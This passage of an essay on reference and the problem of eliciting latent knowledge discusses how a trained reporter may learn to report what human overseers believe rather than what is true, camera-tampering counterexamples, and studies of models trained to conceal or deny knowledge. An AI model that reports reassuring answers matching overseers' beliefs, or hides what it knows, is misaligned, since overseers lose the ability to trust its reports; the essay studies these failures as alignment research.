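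The world reading also assumes that we can say what the AI's variables stand for, even when some of the AI's beliefs about those things are false. Cappelen and Dever (2021) address this assumption in *Making AI Intelligible*. In their main example, a neural network called SmartCredit gives a woman named Lucie a score of 550 and rejects her mortgage application. She asks what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness, which the bank's diagram of the network doesn't explain. Cappelen and Dever defend an externalist answer and adapt Kripke's account to AI systems, starting from the idea that the output gets its meaning from its causal history, which includes the network's training on millions of old cases scored by human assessors. If they are right, the causal standard uses causal history to connect both the human word and the AI's variable to diamonds.

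### Causal validity semantics

The idea of tying an AI's concepts to their causes is older than ELK. In 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, proposed that an AI should treat its description of its goal as a hypothesis about something outside itself. If it gave the description a 90% chance of being correct, and a plan a 90% chance of meeting the description, it would give the plan an 81% chance of achieving the real goal. The AI would treat the programmers' statements as evidence about that goal, and the programmers could correct those statements.

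Yudkowsky then extended the idea to the AI's whole design, calling it *causal validity semantics*. The AI would regard itself as the result of a causal chain that runs back through the programmers' keystrokes to their intentions. Some causes along the chain are extraneous, such as a typing error, a bug or a bit flipped by radiation. Someone who meant to type "friendly" would delete a stray "q" from the middle of the word. The AI would likewise correct its own code, aiming for the design that the programmers should have written. A mailing-list post defending the design described the goal as a strategy that would work despite any imaginable error, but acknowledged that enough coordinated errors would break any physical system.

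Causal validity semantics traces a goal back to the people who set it, while the causal standard traces a word back to the samples people applied it to. In both, the source takes precedence over mistakes made along the way. Both also have the weakness of depending on intentions. Nobody can tell which causes are extraneous without knowing what the programmers intended, and Kripke's chain works only if speakers intend to keep a word's reference. Yudkowsky identified a further problem with his causal validity semantics. If an effect can't be more valid than its causes, the chain needs a valid beginning, but it runs back through evolution to events that were neither valid nor invalid. The causal theory of reference avoids this problem because its chain can stop at the sample stones.

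### Diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds

A later proposal is closer to the causal standard. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, considers how to teach an AI a concept by showing it examples through a webcam. The AI receives only pixels. The teacher wants it to learn that the concept applies to something that caused the pixels, but it could instead learn that the concept applies to the pattern of pixels. It could then satisfy its goal by holding a picture in front of the camera. The same Arbital entry describes a toy version of the problem, in which researchers would have to build an algorithm that has a causal model of its environment and could fool its own senses, and then show that it still pursues the cause.

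Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* applies this standard to the agent that is supposed to make diamonds, and suggests identifying diamonds as "the causes of pictures of diamonds". In the vault model, that means starting from V and following the arrows backwards. This works only if the model has arrows to follow. An agent that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its camera feed will find programs that predict the feed well, but nobody will know what any part of them means except the output. One of these programs might simulate a universe in which a superintelligent civilisation arises, and then get that civilisation to make the forecasts. To find diamonds in that program, someone would have to decode the universe, find the civilisation and read its thoughts.

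Arbital proposes restricting the agent to hypotheses with a readable causal structure. It gives the dynamic Bayesian network as an unrealistic example. This is a Bayes net that repeats its variables at each time step, with arrows showing how each step depends on earlier ones. In such a network, "the cause of a picture of a diamond" at least has a meaning. The restriction might not be enough, though. If the network has no natural way to represent the environment directly, it might represent a computer that simulates the environment, and its arrows would then show how that computer works.

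Even if we can read the AI's network, a picture or a label still has many causes. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* traces a label back from a button press, through one user's judgement and another user's choice of object, to the object itself and the farm it came from. The teacher means only one of these causes, and the phrase "the cause" doesn't identify which one.

The AI's model may also be mistaken about where its pictures come from. Arbital describes an attack, credited to Christiano, that would work on an AI advanced enough to reason about distant superintelligences. Such a superintelligence could predictably decide to simulate many AIs that can't tell their situation from this one's. The AI might then conclude that it's probably in a simulation, where the cause of a diamond picture is whatever the simulator chooses. On the model reading, "diamond" would now match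 something under the simulator's control. On the world reading, the AI has made a mistake and the word refers to what it always did. (If the AI really were in a simulation along with everyone who ever used the word, both readings would follow the word to some state of the simulator's computer.)

### Carrying a word through a change of physics

In a comment on Arbital's entry, Christiano questioned whether a change of ontology poses a separate problem. He argued that under a new theory of physics, the AI could relearn what a "programmer" is the same way it first learned it or, more likely, its beliefs about what the word refers to would adjust along with its beliefs about physics. He attributed the difficulty to the example of diamonds, which is so simple that people are tempted to write the definition directly into the AI's model of the world. Six months later, he wrote that he still considered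 this a serious concern and that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, had independently responded the same way.

The causal procedure partly supports his view. When the agent that models carbon atoms as basic objects discovers nuclei, the groundings remain the same events. The agent runs the procedure again and finds that nearly all the samples consist of nuclei with six protons, bound together by shared electrons. This gives it a candidate for the missing formula for utility rebinding. About one carbon atom in a hundred in an ordinary diamond is carbon-13, so the samples' shared nature can't depend on an exact number of neutrons, which is a reason to count carbon-14 as well.

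But rerunning the same mechanism also preserves its mistakes. If the AI first learned "diamond" as "whatever people believe to be a diamond", it can keep that mistaken concept through any revolution in physics. Christiano's argument shows that new physics needn't be a special obstacle, provided the AI first learned the right concept.

### Miasma

Christiano and colleagues judge miasma "present" for the flu at the party and "absent" for the poisoning, and both verdicts closely follow the steps of the procedure. Suppose that the overseers' groundings of "miasma" are earlier outbreaks of flu. In the AI's model, a virus caused nearly all of them, and it explains why people who had been together fell ill together. The flu at the party has the same cause, but the poisoning has a different kind of cause, even if its symptoms fit the overseers' theory well. Christiano and colleagues say it produces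 the same pattern of correlations "by coincidence". The overseers' beliefs are the same in both cases, so the two answers must differ because of the causes.

They give the case less weight than this neat fit might suggest. They say they would never accept miasma as a compelling counterexample to a proposed solution, because the overseers' model of it is too thin to support unambiguous statements. In their view, clarifying what the AI should say would be "a philosophical rather than ML problem".

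The caution seems justified, since people don't always take a failed theory's terms to refer to the real causes of what it tried to explain. Le Verrier inferred Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and astronomers found it. He also posited a planet called Vulcan to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. The curvature of space and time near the sun causes that anomaly, but nobody concludes that "Vulcan" refers to the curvature. Most people today would likewise say that miasma never existed. People also blamed miasma for cholera and malaria, which have different causes from flu and from each other, so a fuller set of groundings would have no shared nature.

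Another of their examples has the same structure but is much less ambiguous. Alice asks Bob for the capital of France and he says "Paris". She thinks he said it because he learned it at school, although she has no idea how brains store and recall facts. If someone has replaced the part of Bob's brain that does this with a tiny machine that works out the answer and makes him say it, Christiano and colleagues consider it unambiguously wrong for an AI to confirm her explanation. Her explanation depends on the usual mechanism, whatever that turns out to be, much as what "water" referred to in 1700 depended on a composition that nobody knew. When Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says "7", she has no explanation beyond chance, so Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the AI's answer even if tiny machines had influenced his choice.

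### Whether clear failures need a theory of reference

One might object that we don't need to settle on a theory of reference for now. Christiano and colleagues reject a proposed method if they find even one case where it gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and recognizing such a case doesn't require a theory of reference. Everyone agrees that an empty pedestal holds no diamond, whether they follow Kripke, Searle or no theory at all.

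This is a good reason not to wait for a theory of reference before looking for failures, but it is weaker as an account of how to recognise success. Someone constructing a counterexample can stipulate in human words what happened, for example that the thief took the diamond and tampered with the camera. People running a vault can't stipulate this. They have an unfamiliar network and a reporter's answer, and they must translate the network before they can describe the case as a theft. Christiano and colleagues want an account of how people would recognise the right correspondence for any Bayes net, and clear counterexamples don't provide one.

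The vault's search also makes unclear cases more common, because it favours any plan that gets a "yes". If the reporter would accept a lump of moissanite thinly coated in real diamond, the search may well find a plan that leaves one on the pedestal. Christiano and colleagues can reply that a doubtful case is already a bad sign, so the reporter should answer "yes" only when the case is clear. That rule seems sensible, and it requires less than a full theory of what "diamond" refers to. But the reporter still needs at least a rough idea of what the word applies to in order to tell which stones people would find doubtful if they knew all the facts.

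## Why tracing human labels to their causes tends to find human beliefs

The procedure kept D in the vault model because we had already said that the human was talking about the pedestal. Developers who train a reporter on labels don't supply that information. They reward the reporter for matching what people said and hope that the best match is the variable the word refers to, but in the vault model the best match is B.

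### Belief screens off the diamond

In the vault model, D can affect L only through B. In statistical terms, B *screens off* D from L, which means that once we know what the human believes, learning whether the diamond is really there doesn't help us predict her label.

The *mutual information* I(X; Y) is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. I(X; Y | Z) is the same quantity for someone who already knows Z. Screening off means that

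I(L; D | B) = 0.

The chain rule for information gives two ways of dividing up what B and D together reveal about L:

I(L; B, D) = I(L; B) + I(L; D | B) = I(L; D) + I(L; B | D).

Since I(L; D | B) is zero, I(L; B) equals I(L; D) + I(L; B | D). Mutual information is never negative, so I(L; B) is at least as large as I(L; D). The difference, I(L; B | D), is the information beliefs provide about the labels beyond what the truth provides.

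Suppose a human labels 1,000 scenes. The diamond is in place in 500 and missing from the other 500, but in 20 of the scenes without it, a screen in front of the camera fools her into thinking it is there, so she labels 520 scenes "yes". A reporter that tracks whether the diamond is in place (D) gets 20 labels wrong, while one that tracks whether she believes it is (B) gets none wrong. B carries 0.999 bits of information about each label, and D carries 0.878.

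The inequality holds whenever every causal route from the diamond to the label passes through the human's belief, even if she is careful. Replacing her with an instrument creates the same problem. If the labels come from a scale under the pedestal, the scale's reading screens off the diamond from the labels, and a reporter that tracks the reading will match the labels even when the scale is wrong.

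Arbital reached the same conclusion informally and followed it further along the causal chain. In its example, a person labels objects by pressing a button, and one day she slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry. Even a perfect model of her beliefs fails to predict that label, but a model that includes banana peels on the floor can predict it. For an AI that understands enough of the causal chain, the best predictor of the labels is whatever makes the button go down.

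### What decides a tie

If the labels contain no errors, B and D agree in every scene and the two reporters get the same score. The result of training then depends on the learner's *inductive bias*, its tendency to learn some functions rather than others that fit equally well.

A bias towards D could survive a few errors, for example if the learner chooses the reporter with the shortest total description, including a list of the labels that the reporter gets wrong. If D gets 20 of 1,000 scenes wrong, listing them takes about 138 bits, so the learner still chooses D if the rule for reading B is more than 138 bits longer than the rule for reading D. With a million scenes and the same 2% error rate, the list takes about 141,000 bits, so more data of the same quality favours B.

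Christiano and colleagues consider errors in the labels the easier part of the problem. They suggest penalising an answer only when a human is confident that another answer is better, and training an AI critic to point out how the human might be wrong. Developers could also recheck the few labels that most influence how the reporter answers in confusing cases. They think developers who take such care may achieve error rates as low as one in a billion. They worry more about the tie, which would remain even if the data were perfect.

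A direct translator can be more complex than a human simulator, even though it needs only a function for each concept and the simulator needs the human's whole model of the world. The human's model has a fixed size, while the functions can grow without any obvious limit as the predictor's variables get further from human concepts. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. Suppose humans in this world know only large objects made of many cells. The translator has to store the full pattern of cells for each object, so its length grows in proportion to the pattern's size. The human's rules for how the objects behave grow more slowly, and at some size they become shorter than the translator.

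The predictor may already contain a good model of people, since it has to forecast what they do. A reporter that can reuse this model has to learn almost nothing more to get B.

### How far back to go

A jeweller's use of "diamond" has many causes besides the stone in front of her, so a causal theory needs a rule that picks out the stone from among them. A rule that picks the best predictor of the word's use fails, because it picks her belief about the stone or a cause even closer to the utterance.

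Tracing causes as far back as possible goes past the thing a word refers to. Suppose that all the groundings of "diamond" involve stones from one mine. The eruption that carried the stones up from the earth's mantle is a common cause of them all, but it brought up garnets too. The star that made the carbon is an earlier common cause, but some of that carbon is now graphite. The camera's power supply is also a cause of every "yes" in the vault.

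The American philosopher Donald Davidson used the relations between speakers to settle where to stop tracing causes. He held that whatever prompts a speaker to make simple remarks like "There is a cow" helps determine what those remarks mean, as Verheggen (2018) explains in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*. His mentor, W. V. O. Quine, had taken the relevant cause to be the stimulation of the speaker's senses. Davidson took it to be the cow, and argued that it takes a second person to single the cow out. Davidson calls this *triangulation*, a "three-way relation among two speakers and a common world", in a passage that James quotes in *Triangulating Triangulation*. Each speaker responds to the cow and to the other's response. Their retinal images and beliefs differ, but both responses trace back to the same cow.

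This suggests a rule for causal graphs. Follow the arrows back from each observer's use of the word, and stop at the latest variable that lies on both paths. (Davidson had something more ambitious in mind. He thought that the interaction gives words their content, where this rule only looks for a content they already have.)

Suppose two people label the vault's scenes from the same monitor. Each has her own belief, so the arrows run V → B₁ → L₁ and V → B₂ → L₂. The latest variable on both paths is V, so the rule picks out the video instead of either person's belief. A reporter that tracks V will still answer "yes" whenever the tampering works. For the rule to pick out D, one observer must learn about the diamond without relying on the camera. If she walks into the vault and touches it, the two paths meet at D.

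Everyday groundings of "diamond" include many such routes, because people have scratched and weighed stones as well as looked at them. If those groundings fix what the word refers to, it doesn't matter that everyone in the vault's control room depends on one camera. But if two observers call a stone a diamond because the same dealer told them so, the latest common cause of their judgments is the dealer's remark. Some philosophers doubt that triangulation can settle how far back in the causal chain a word's referent lies, since two creatures could respond to each other while each responded only to patterns of stimulation.

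The search for a latest common cause also appears in the Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, with sensors in place of speakers. A glider is a small pattern that travels diagonally across the Game of Life's grid. Scientists who know nothing about cells have two sensors, 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and notice that the second fires 100 steps after the first much more often than it would by chance (on 0.01% of steps rather than 0.0001%). They suppose that something travels between the sensors, call it a "glider", and train a model that reproduces the correlation. To find gliders in the model, they look for whatever explains the correlation there.

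The explanation also covers how gliders usually form, so if a machine starts producing gliders, the method flags them as anomalies even though they are real gliders. Looking for the *latest* common cause of the two firings might leave out that earlier history, but the Alignment Research Center was not sure that this would work.

Surprisingly, the same approach implies that a perfect atomic replica of a strawberry would not be a strawberry, because a copying machine would explain why its colour, seeds and flavour occur together, and something else explains this in ordinary strawberries. If the underlying nature of strawberries is in their cells, the replica would count as a strawberry under the schema for kind words, which includes anything that shares this nature, whatever its origin. The two approaches should agree more often about diamonds, because a lattice of carbon atoms explains both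 their hardness and their brilliance, wherever the lattice came from.

### A penalty on downstream variables

Christiano and colleagues tried to make training favour causes further back. A predictor that works out events in order computes the theft before it computes the video of what happened afterwards. The reporter can read any of the predictor's internal values, but training penalises it for all the computation that went into producing the ones it reads. The penalty also covers the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the work itself.

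Suppose a robber puts up a fake screen and steals the diamond, and much later the screen rips on camera. A direct translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft. The human simulator has to compute the rest of the video, because its answer depends on whether the human will notice anything.

In the counterexample, a more careful robber first tampers with the camera so well that nobody could ever find out, and he will steal the diamond only if he can do it undetected. When he tampers with the camera, the predictor hasn't yet computed whether he will take the diamond, but it's already clear that the human won't believe he did. A reporter that stops at that point and answers that the diamond is still there gets a smaller penalty than an honest one.

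In the vault model, this can happen without the reporter ever reading a belief. V is 1 if D or T is 1, and B copies V. So a reporter can read T first, answer "yes" if someone has tampered with the camera, and otherwise read D and report that. This gives the human simulator's answer in all four cases without reading V or B. If the predictor works out T before D, the reporter also finishes early whenever there has been tampering. Training will reward this shortcut on scenes where someone tampered with the camera but left the diamond alone, since "yes" is then the right answer.

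Arbital had similarly anticipated that if developers forbade an AI from using its model of the person who labels the objects, the AI might use properties of the objects so complicated that they contain an implicit model of that person.

### What the prize proposals added

Many entrants in the Alignment Research Center's competition also tried to exploit the difference between reading causes and reading effects. The center's *ELK prize results* groups the proposals by the counterexamples that defeat them. Some proposals would penalise the reporter for the number of variables it reads. Others would train a second model to reconstruct the video from whatever the reporter reads, and penalise the reporter if the reconstruction succeeds. The careful robber counterexample defeats both, because it can take less information to work out what a human will believe than what is true. Restricting the reporter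 to a small fixed set of variables avoids this problem, but only if the predictor always stores the same sort of fact in the same place. A predictor that keeps a running list of sentences in some internal language might store a given fact anywhere.

A proposal from Abram Demski comes closest to testing a translation by its causal role. The method makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that flips the reporter's answer to a question, then reruns everything downstream. A human judges whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. In a vault scene with the diamond in place and no tampering, if the reporter reads D, changing its answer to "no" also empties the pedestal in the video. If it reads B, the video still shows a diamond, and the human can see that something is wrong. In the Alignment Research Center's counterexample, the reporter monitors one part of the predictor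 for signs of such a change. When it detects one, it infers which hypothetical situation the human has in mind and gives the answers she would expect. A tiny change to the monitored part can trigger this, so the search for the smallest change will choose it.

Sam Marks proposed penalising sudden jumps in the reporter's answers. Suppose that in a series of thefts, the robber takes one second to put up the screen, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives nearly the same answer each time, while the human simulator switches from "no" to "yes" once the screen goes up too fast to see. The penalty works only if similar states of the world have similar representations in the predictor, and they may not. For example, in a predictor that stores sentences, adding the word "not" changes the representation only slightly but makes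 it describe a very different state of the world.

One suggested way to break the screening-off is to simulate a vault, where a programmer can copy the labels directly from D without asking anyone what they believe. But the Alignment Research Center doubts that anyone can build simulations that are varied and realistic enough, and a reporter that translates honestly in simulation might not do so in the real world.

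The counterexample to another family of proposals is less certain. These proposals would compress the predictor's state so that it can still be used to answer many questions but no longer reveals what the video shows. An ideal compressor might do this by simulating the human and storing her conclusions. But the most obvious way to do that requires going through every possible world, and the Alignment Research Center isn't sure a feasible shortcut exists.

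### Do trained models copy their supervisors' mistakes?

The counterexamples describe possible results of training, and experiments can test whether they occur. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained large language models on labels written by smaller, less accurate ones. The large models became more accurate than the small ones, so they had not simply learned to copy the labels. This is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues pointed out that the human case is different in an important way, because a model trained on human writing probably represents human errors well and may have no comparable representation of a small model's errors. In terms of the vault, the large models may not have had a B to find.

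In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, so that a false answer was available alongside the true one. They then trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, on the models' internal activations, and the probes could recover the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong. So a learner with access to both a true and a false answer sometimes finds the true one, at least when the learner is a simple probe and the errors follow an artificial rule.

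Roger and colleagues (2023) studied instruments instead of people in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They built four text datasets in which several measurements are meant to show whether an event took place. The task is to determine, when every measurement is positive, whether the event happened or something interfered with the measurements. Their methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but left considerable room for improvement.

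In several later experiments, researchers tried to extract information that a model conceals. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it, then recovered the word both by prompting and by examining the model's internals. In a larger study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), they trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One family wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's sex. The most effective techniques supplied the opening words of a reply and let the model continue. These results bear on lying more than on the choice between D and B, because the researchers knew the secret and could check the answer.

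*Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows. *MechELK* (2026) describes a method that locates internal representations, checks by causal probing that they aren't spurious correlations, and then uses them to bring out hidden knowledge. It reports finding such knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's output was wrong or evasive. The causal check improves on correlation alone, but it may not exclude B, because a human-belief variable isn't a spurious correlation. Computing and using that variable helps a model predict what people say.

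Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues report a more directly relevant result. Their elicitation methods performed worse when a prompt mentioned a character's opinion, because the methods could then find that opinion instead of the truth.

### The causal theorist's reply

A causal theorist can accept the derivation and deny that it is about reference. If a word referred to whatever best predicts its use, it would be almost impossible to misapply a word. A prospector who called a lump of pyrites "gold" would have been right, because he believed it was gold. On Kripke's account he was wrong, because the lump lacked the nature that nearly all the samples shared. (The disjunction problem is whether a causal theory can justify that verdict when fakes also prompt people to use the word.) Similarly, the human misapplied "diamond" in the 20 tampered scenes, where there was no diamond. A reporter that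 translates her word correctly should disagree with those labels.

This reply seems right, but it means that developers can't choose a reporter by its score, because the correct reporter matches 980 of the 1,000 labels and the human simulator matches all of them. Looking for a reporter that scores 980 wouldn't help either, because there are more than 10⁴¹ ways to miss exactly 20 labels out of 1,000. Developers would need evidence other than the labels to tell which 20 are mistakes.

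Interventions could help pick out the variable that matches "diamond". People know that lying to the owner doesn't make her diamond disappear, and that putting a screen in front of a camera doesn't create one. So the variable shouldn't change when only B changes, which excludes B, or when someone tampers with the camera, which excludes V and the shortcut that answers "yes" if either D or T is 1. D passes both tests. But to run them, the developers must first find B and T in the predictor, and any labels they have for those variables face the same difficulty. They must also write down what a diamond does and doesn't depend on, which is already part of describing diamonds.

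## Samples that belong to many kinds at once

Developers who have traced a jeweller's word "diamond" past her beliefs and her eyesight to the stone on her tray still have to decide which kind of thing the word names. The stone is a diamond, a piece of carbon, a mineral, a gem and a crystal, and she was in causal contact with all five. "Yes" would be the correct answer for a lump of graphite on the vault's pedestal if her word named carbon, or for a ruby if it named gems.

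Philosophers call this the *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as", because it is unclear whether she named the stone as a diamond, as carbon or as something else. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny made it well known in a 1987 textbook, and *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved* (Papic 2024) traces it to a 1983 paper by Sterelny.

### What more samples can rule out

More samples can rule out some of the kinds a word might refer to. Once people also apply "diamond" to the grit on a drill bit, the word can't mean a kind of gem. But every diamond is carbon and a crystal, so no number of diamonds can rule out carbon or crystal as the meaning. People have to say that the word doesn't apply to something else. A jeweller who says that graphite isn't diamond rules out carbon, and if she adds that quartz isn't either, she rules out crystal and mineral.

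The philosopher Max Deutsch thinks that causation alone settles which kind a word refers to. When hot acid shatters a beaker, the heat breaks the glass and the acidity doesn't. Similarly, he argues, an elephant causes someone to coin the word "elephant" because it is an elephant, not because it is loud. Papic replies that too many properties pass this test. Nobody would have named the elephant if it had been microscopic or on another continent, yet "elephant" doesn't mean a large thing nearby. The thickness of the glass also helped to break the beaker, but a broken beaker can have several causes, while a word needs one referent. And if the jeweller can't tell moissanite from diamond by eye, she would have said "diamond" even if her stone had been moissanite, so it's doubtful that she said the word because the stone was a diamond.

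The causal procedure narrows the options better, because it looks for a nature that explains the properties people recognise the samples by. In *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*, Schloeder describes a recent theory of this type, which picks out the property that explains most of a sample's other properties and why they occur together. Being carbon doesn't explain why the stone is hard, since graphite is carbon too, and neither does being a crystal, a mineral or a gem. The stone's lattice does explain its hardness, so "diamond" is the only one of the five options left.

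But people already had words for those five options, and an AI with a finer ontology would have more. The lattice of ordinary diamond has cubic symmetry, while that of lonsdaleite, a mineral found in meteorites, has hexagonal symmetry, although in both each carbon atom bonds to four others. Either "cubic carbon lattice" or "any lattice of carbon atoms with four bonds each" would explain why jewellers' stones are hard. The AI might also sort stones by their isotopes or defects. Many mined diamonds contain clusters of nitrogen atoms that tint them yellow, so "cubic carbon with clustered nitrogen" explains everything about those stones that "cubic carbon" does, and their colour as well.

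If the AI distinguishes ten classes of stone that nobody has yet judged to be diamond or not, then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sets of things fit everything people have said. Each time people judge another class, the number halves. Requiring the things in a set to share a nature rules out most of the sets at once. But the AI can always draw further distinctions, and some of them will divide one shared nature into two that fit the samples equally well.

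### Jade and carbon-14

Scientists sometimes acquire a finer ontology themselves, and how speakers then use an old word may show what it referred to. Putnam mentioned "jade", which applies to two minerals, nephrite (a silicate of calcium and magnesium) and jadeite (a silicate of sodium and aluminium). He said the Chinese don't recognise a difference.

The philosopher Joseph LaPorte tells the history differently. Chinese carvers had worked nephrite for thousands of years when jadeite began to arrive in quantity in the late eighteenth century, and they could tell that it was a different stone. According to Metapsychology's review of *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, they extended their word for jade to it only after a period of debate and uncertainty. On this account, they faced the same choice as Putnam's visitors to Twin Earth and decided the opposite way. Longy (2018), in *Do we need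 two notions of natural kind*, agrees that "jade" behaved like a word for a natural kind until the 1860s, but finds the existing accounts of it inconsistent and thinks LaPorte's does not solve the problem. She proposes separating scientific natural kinds from common ones.

Whichever history is right, the result of the causal procedure depends on when the developers stop collecting groundings, and the procedure doesn't specify a date. If they stop in 1750, nearly all the samples are nephrite, so a jadeite bowl isn't jade. If they continue to the present, the samples have two natures, nephrite and jadeite, and neither covers nearly all of them.

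Carbon-14 raises the problem in a case that no speaker has yet had to deal with. The carbon-13 in ordinary diamonds was an inconclusive reason to count carbon-14 too. Carbon-14 is radioactive, with a half-life of about 5,700 years, and mined diamonds are so old that they contain practically none. Both "atoms with six protons" and "stable atoms with six protons" therefore fit every stone that jewellers have handled.

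Arbital compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. People can agree on every fact about a chimpanzee's brain and still disagree about how much to care about it, and rewriting "person" in terms of brain regions would implicitly settle that disagreement. Someone who values diamonds for their hardness might count a carbon-14 crystal as one, while someone who wants diamonds to last forever would not, since half the crystal's atoms will decay into nitrogen in 5,700 years. Arbital suggests separating the formal task of carrying a concept into a new ontology from deciding edge cases.

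### Newton's "mass"

In a 1973 paper, the philosopher Hartry Field described a word that had two equally good referents. Isaac Newton believed that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and that its mass is the same whoever measures it. In special relativity no single quantity satisfies both. *Proper mass*, m₀, is the same for every observer. *Relativistic mass*, which gives the momentum when multiplied by the velocity v, is

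m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. At 60% of the speed of light, m is 25% larger than m₀. At the speed of the earth in its orbit, the two differ by about five parts in a billion, so nothing that Newton could measure distinguished them.

Field concluded that there is no fact about which of the two Newton meant, and that Newton's word "mass" *partially referred* to both. A sentence containing the word is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. "It takes more force to accelerate a body of greater mass" is true. "Momentum is mass times velocity" is true only of relativistic mass, so it is neither true nor false. The conjunction of Newton's two beliefs is false, because each reading makes one of them false.

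This is better than saying that Newton referred to nothing, which would make all his mechanics untrue. It also lets an AI use a human word that matches two of its variables without treating the word as if it matched only one.

### Phlogiston, and a rule for each sentence

Philip Kitcher argued in 1978 that different uses of one term can also have different referents. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that things release a substance called phlogiston into the air when they burn. When Joseph Priestley heated a red compound of mercury and obtained a gas in which candles burned very brightly, he took it for air without phlogiston and called it "dephlogisticated air". Phlogiston doesn't exist, so if the phrase always meant "air without the substance that burning releases", it never referred to any particular gas. But Priestley also breathed the gas, which was oxygen, and he was surely saying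 something true about it when he reported that his chest felt light afterwards.

On Kitcher's view, different events can fix a term's referent on different occasions. In some of these events people encountered a sample, and in others they adopted a description. An interpreter should choose the event that best explains why the speaker said what he did. Priestley referred to oxygen when he described how breathing dephlogisticated air felt, because he was relying on his encounters with the gas. When he used his theory to explain what dephlogisticated air was, he was relying on the description, and the phrase referred to nothing.

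An AI could turn this into a rule for translating sentence by sentence:

1. List the encounters and descriptions from which this use of the word might descend.
2. Find the one that best explains why the speaker is using the word in this sentence.
3. Translate the word, in this sentence only, by whatever that event picks out. If it picks out nothing, tell the speaker so.

If a doctor in 1780 asked whether dephlogisticated air would help a patient breathe, the AI would say that it might. If he asked how much phlogiston the air had lost, the AI would say that phlogiston doesn't exist. A dictionary with one entry per term would lead to a bad answer to one of these questions.

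Suppose a thief replaces the owner's mined diamond in the vault with one grown in a laboratory. If she asks whether her diamond is still there, she means a particular stone, so the answer is "no" whatever kind the new one belongs to. If she asks whether the pedestal holds a diamond hard enough to cut glass, she cares about the crystal lattice, and the answer is "yes". If she asks whether it holds a diamond she can sell as a product of the earth's mantle, the answer is "no".

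The rule requires the AI to model what she has in mind. This is a legitimate use of human-belief variables, because her thoughts help settle which question she asked, not whether the answer is "yes". But a reporter that examined the pedestal first could easily abuse the rule by picking a reading of each question that allows a reassuring answer, so it should fix the reading before it consults the variables for the stone. She may also combine answers that rest on different readings. From "there is a diamond on the pedestal" and "diamonds come from the mantle", she would conclude that the stone came from the mantle. A reporter that changes readings between sentences must therefore say so.

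### Laboratory-grown diamonds

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, has had to decide whether laboratory-grown stones are diamonds. Its older guidance defined a diamond as a "natural mineral", but in 2018 the commissioners voted 5–0 for a revision that removed the word "natural". The FTC justified the change in its *Guides for the Jewelry, Precious Metals, and Pewter Industries* (2018) on the grounds that laboratory-created products with essentially the same optical, physical and chemical properties as mined diamonds "are also diamonds". National Jeweler reported the agency's explanation that only mined stones were on the market when it adopted the old wording in 1956.

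In the official text as of 20 July 2026, a diamond is still "a mineral consisting essentially of pure carbon crystallized in the isometric system". "Isometric" means cubic, so the definition excludes lonsdaleite. It doesn't mention isotopes. It keeps the word "mineral", which many mineralogists reserve for substances that form naturally, so a strict reader could conclude that the old restriction still applies.

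The agency's reasoning sounds like Kripke's. The stones have the properties and structure of diamonds, so they are diamonds, and the old definition had included an incidental fact about the market. But the same guides define a pearl as something formed without any human cause, and they require sellers to make clear that a cultured pearl "is not a pearl", although a mollusc coats it with the same nacre. The FTC is advising sellers on how to avoid misleading reasonable consumers, and it states that the guides don't bind the public. If it were reporting discoveries about underlying natures, it would have trouble defending both definitions.

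Sellers must still disclose that laboratory stones were not mined. Rapaport, a diamond-trade publisher, quoted one reaction to the change: a stone sold simply as a "diamond" must still be natural. Its chairman, Martin Rapaport, complained that the agency had redefined the word.

He is partly right. Before General Electric made its first diamonds in 1954, every sample called a diamond had a cubic carbon lattice and came from nature. The lattice explains why the samples are hard and brilliant, so under the schema for kind words it is the better candidate for what "diamond" refers to. For anyone who cares about those properties, the agency recognised what the word already referred to. But natural origin explains why the stones were rare and expensive. For a buyer who wanted a rare stone from the ground, the agency would have chosen a new referent if it had let sellers use the word without a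 qualifier.

### Whether the old usage was undecided

In *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, LaPorte holds that usage before a scientific discovery often leaves open what a natural-kind word refers to, so speakers who later settle the question either way make no mistake. This opposes the traditional view that scientists discover what such words referred to all along. For example, people first applied "topaz" only to yellow stones and later extended it to blue ones of the same composition, but they kept "ruby" for red stones and call blue ones of the same mineral sapphires.

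Such histories show that speakers chose differently, but not that both choices fitted the old meaning, because people are free to change what a word refers to. Schloeder uses the discovery of isotopes to try to show that both choices can fit. In 1913 the chemist Frederick Soddy recognised that a decay product called Radium G was chemically inseparable from lead but had a different atomic weight. He predicted that such products should be "lead", while his colleague Alexander Russell thought Radium G was another element. Chemists spoke both ways for about a decade, and Schloeder finds no sign that they debated what "lead" really meant. He argues that if the word's referent had been fixed, there would have been a fact for them to discover, and they ought to have looked for it.

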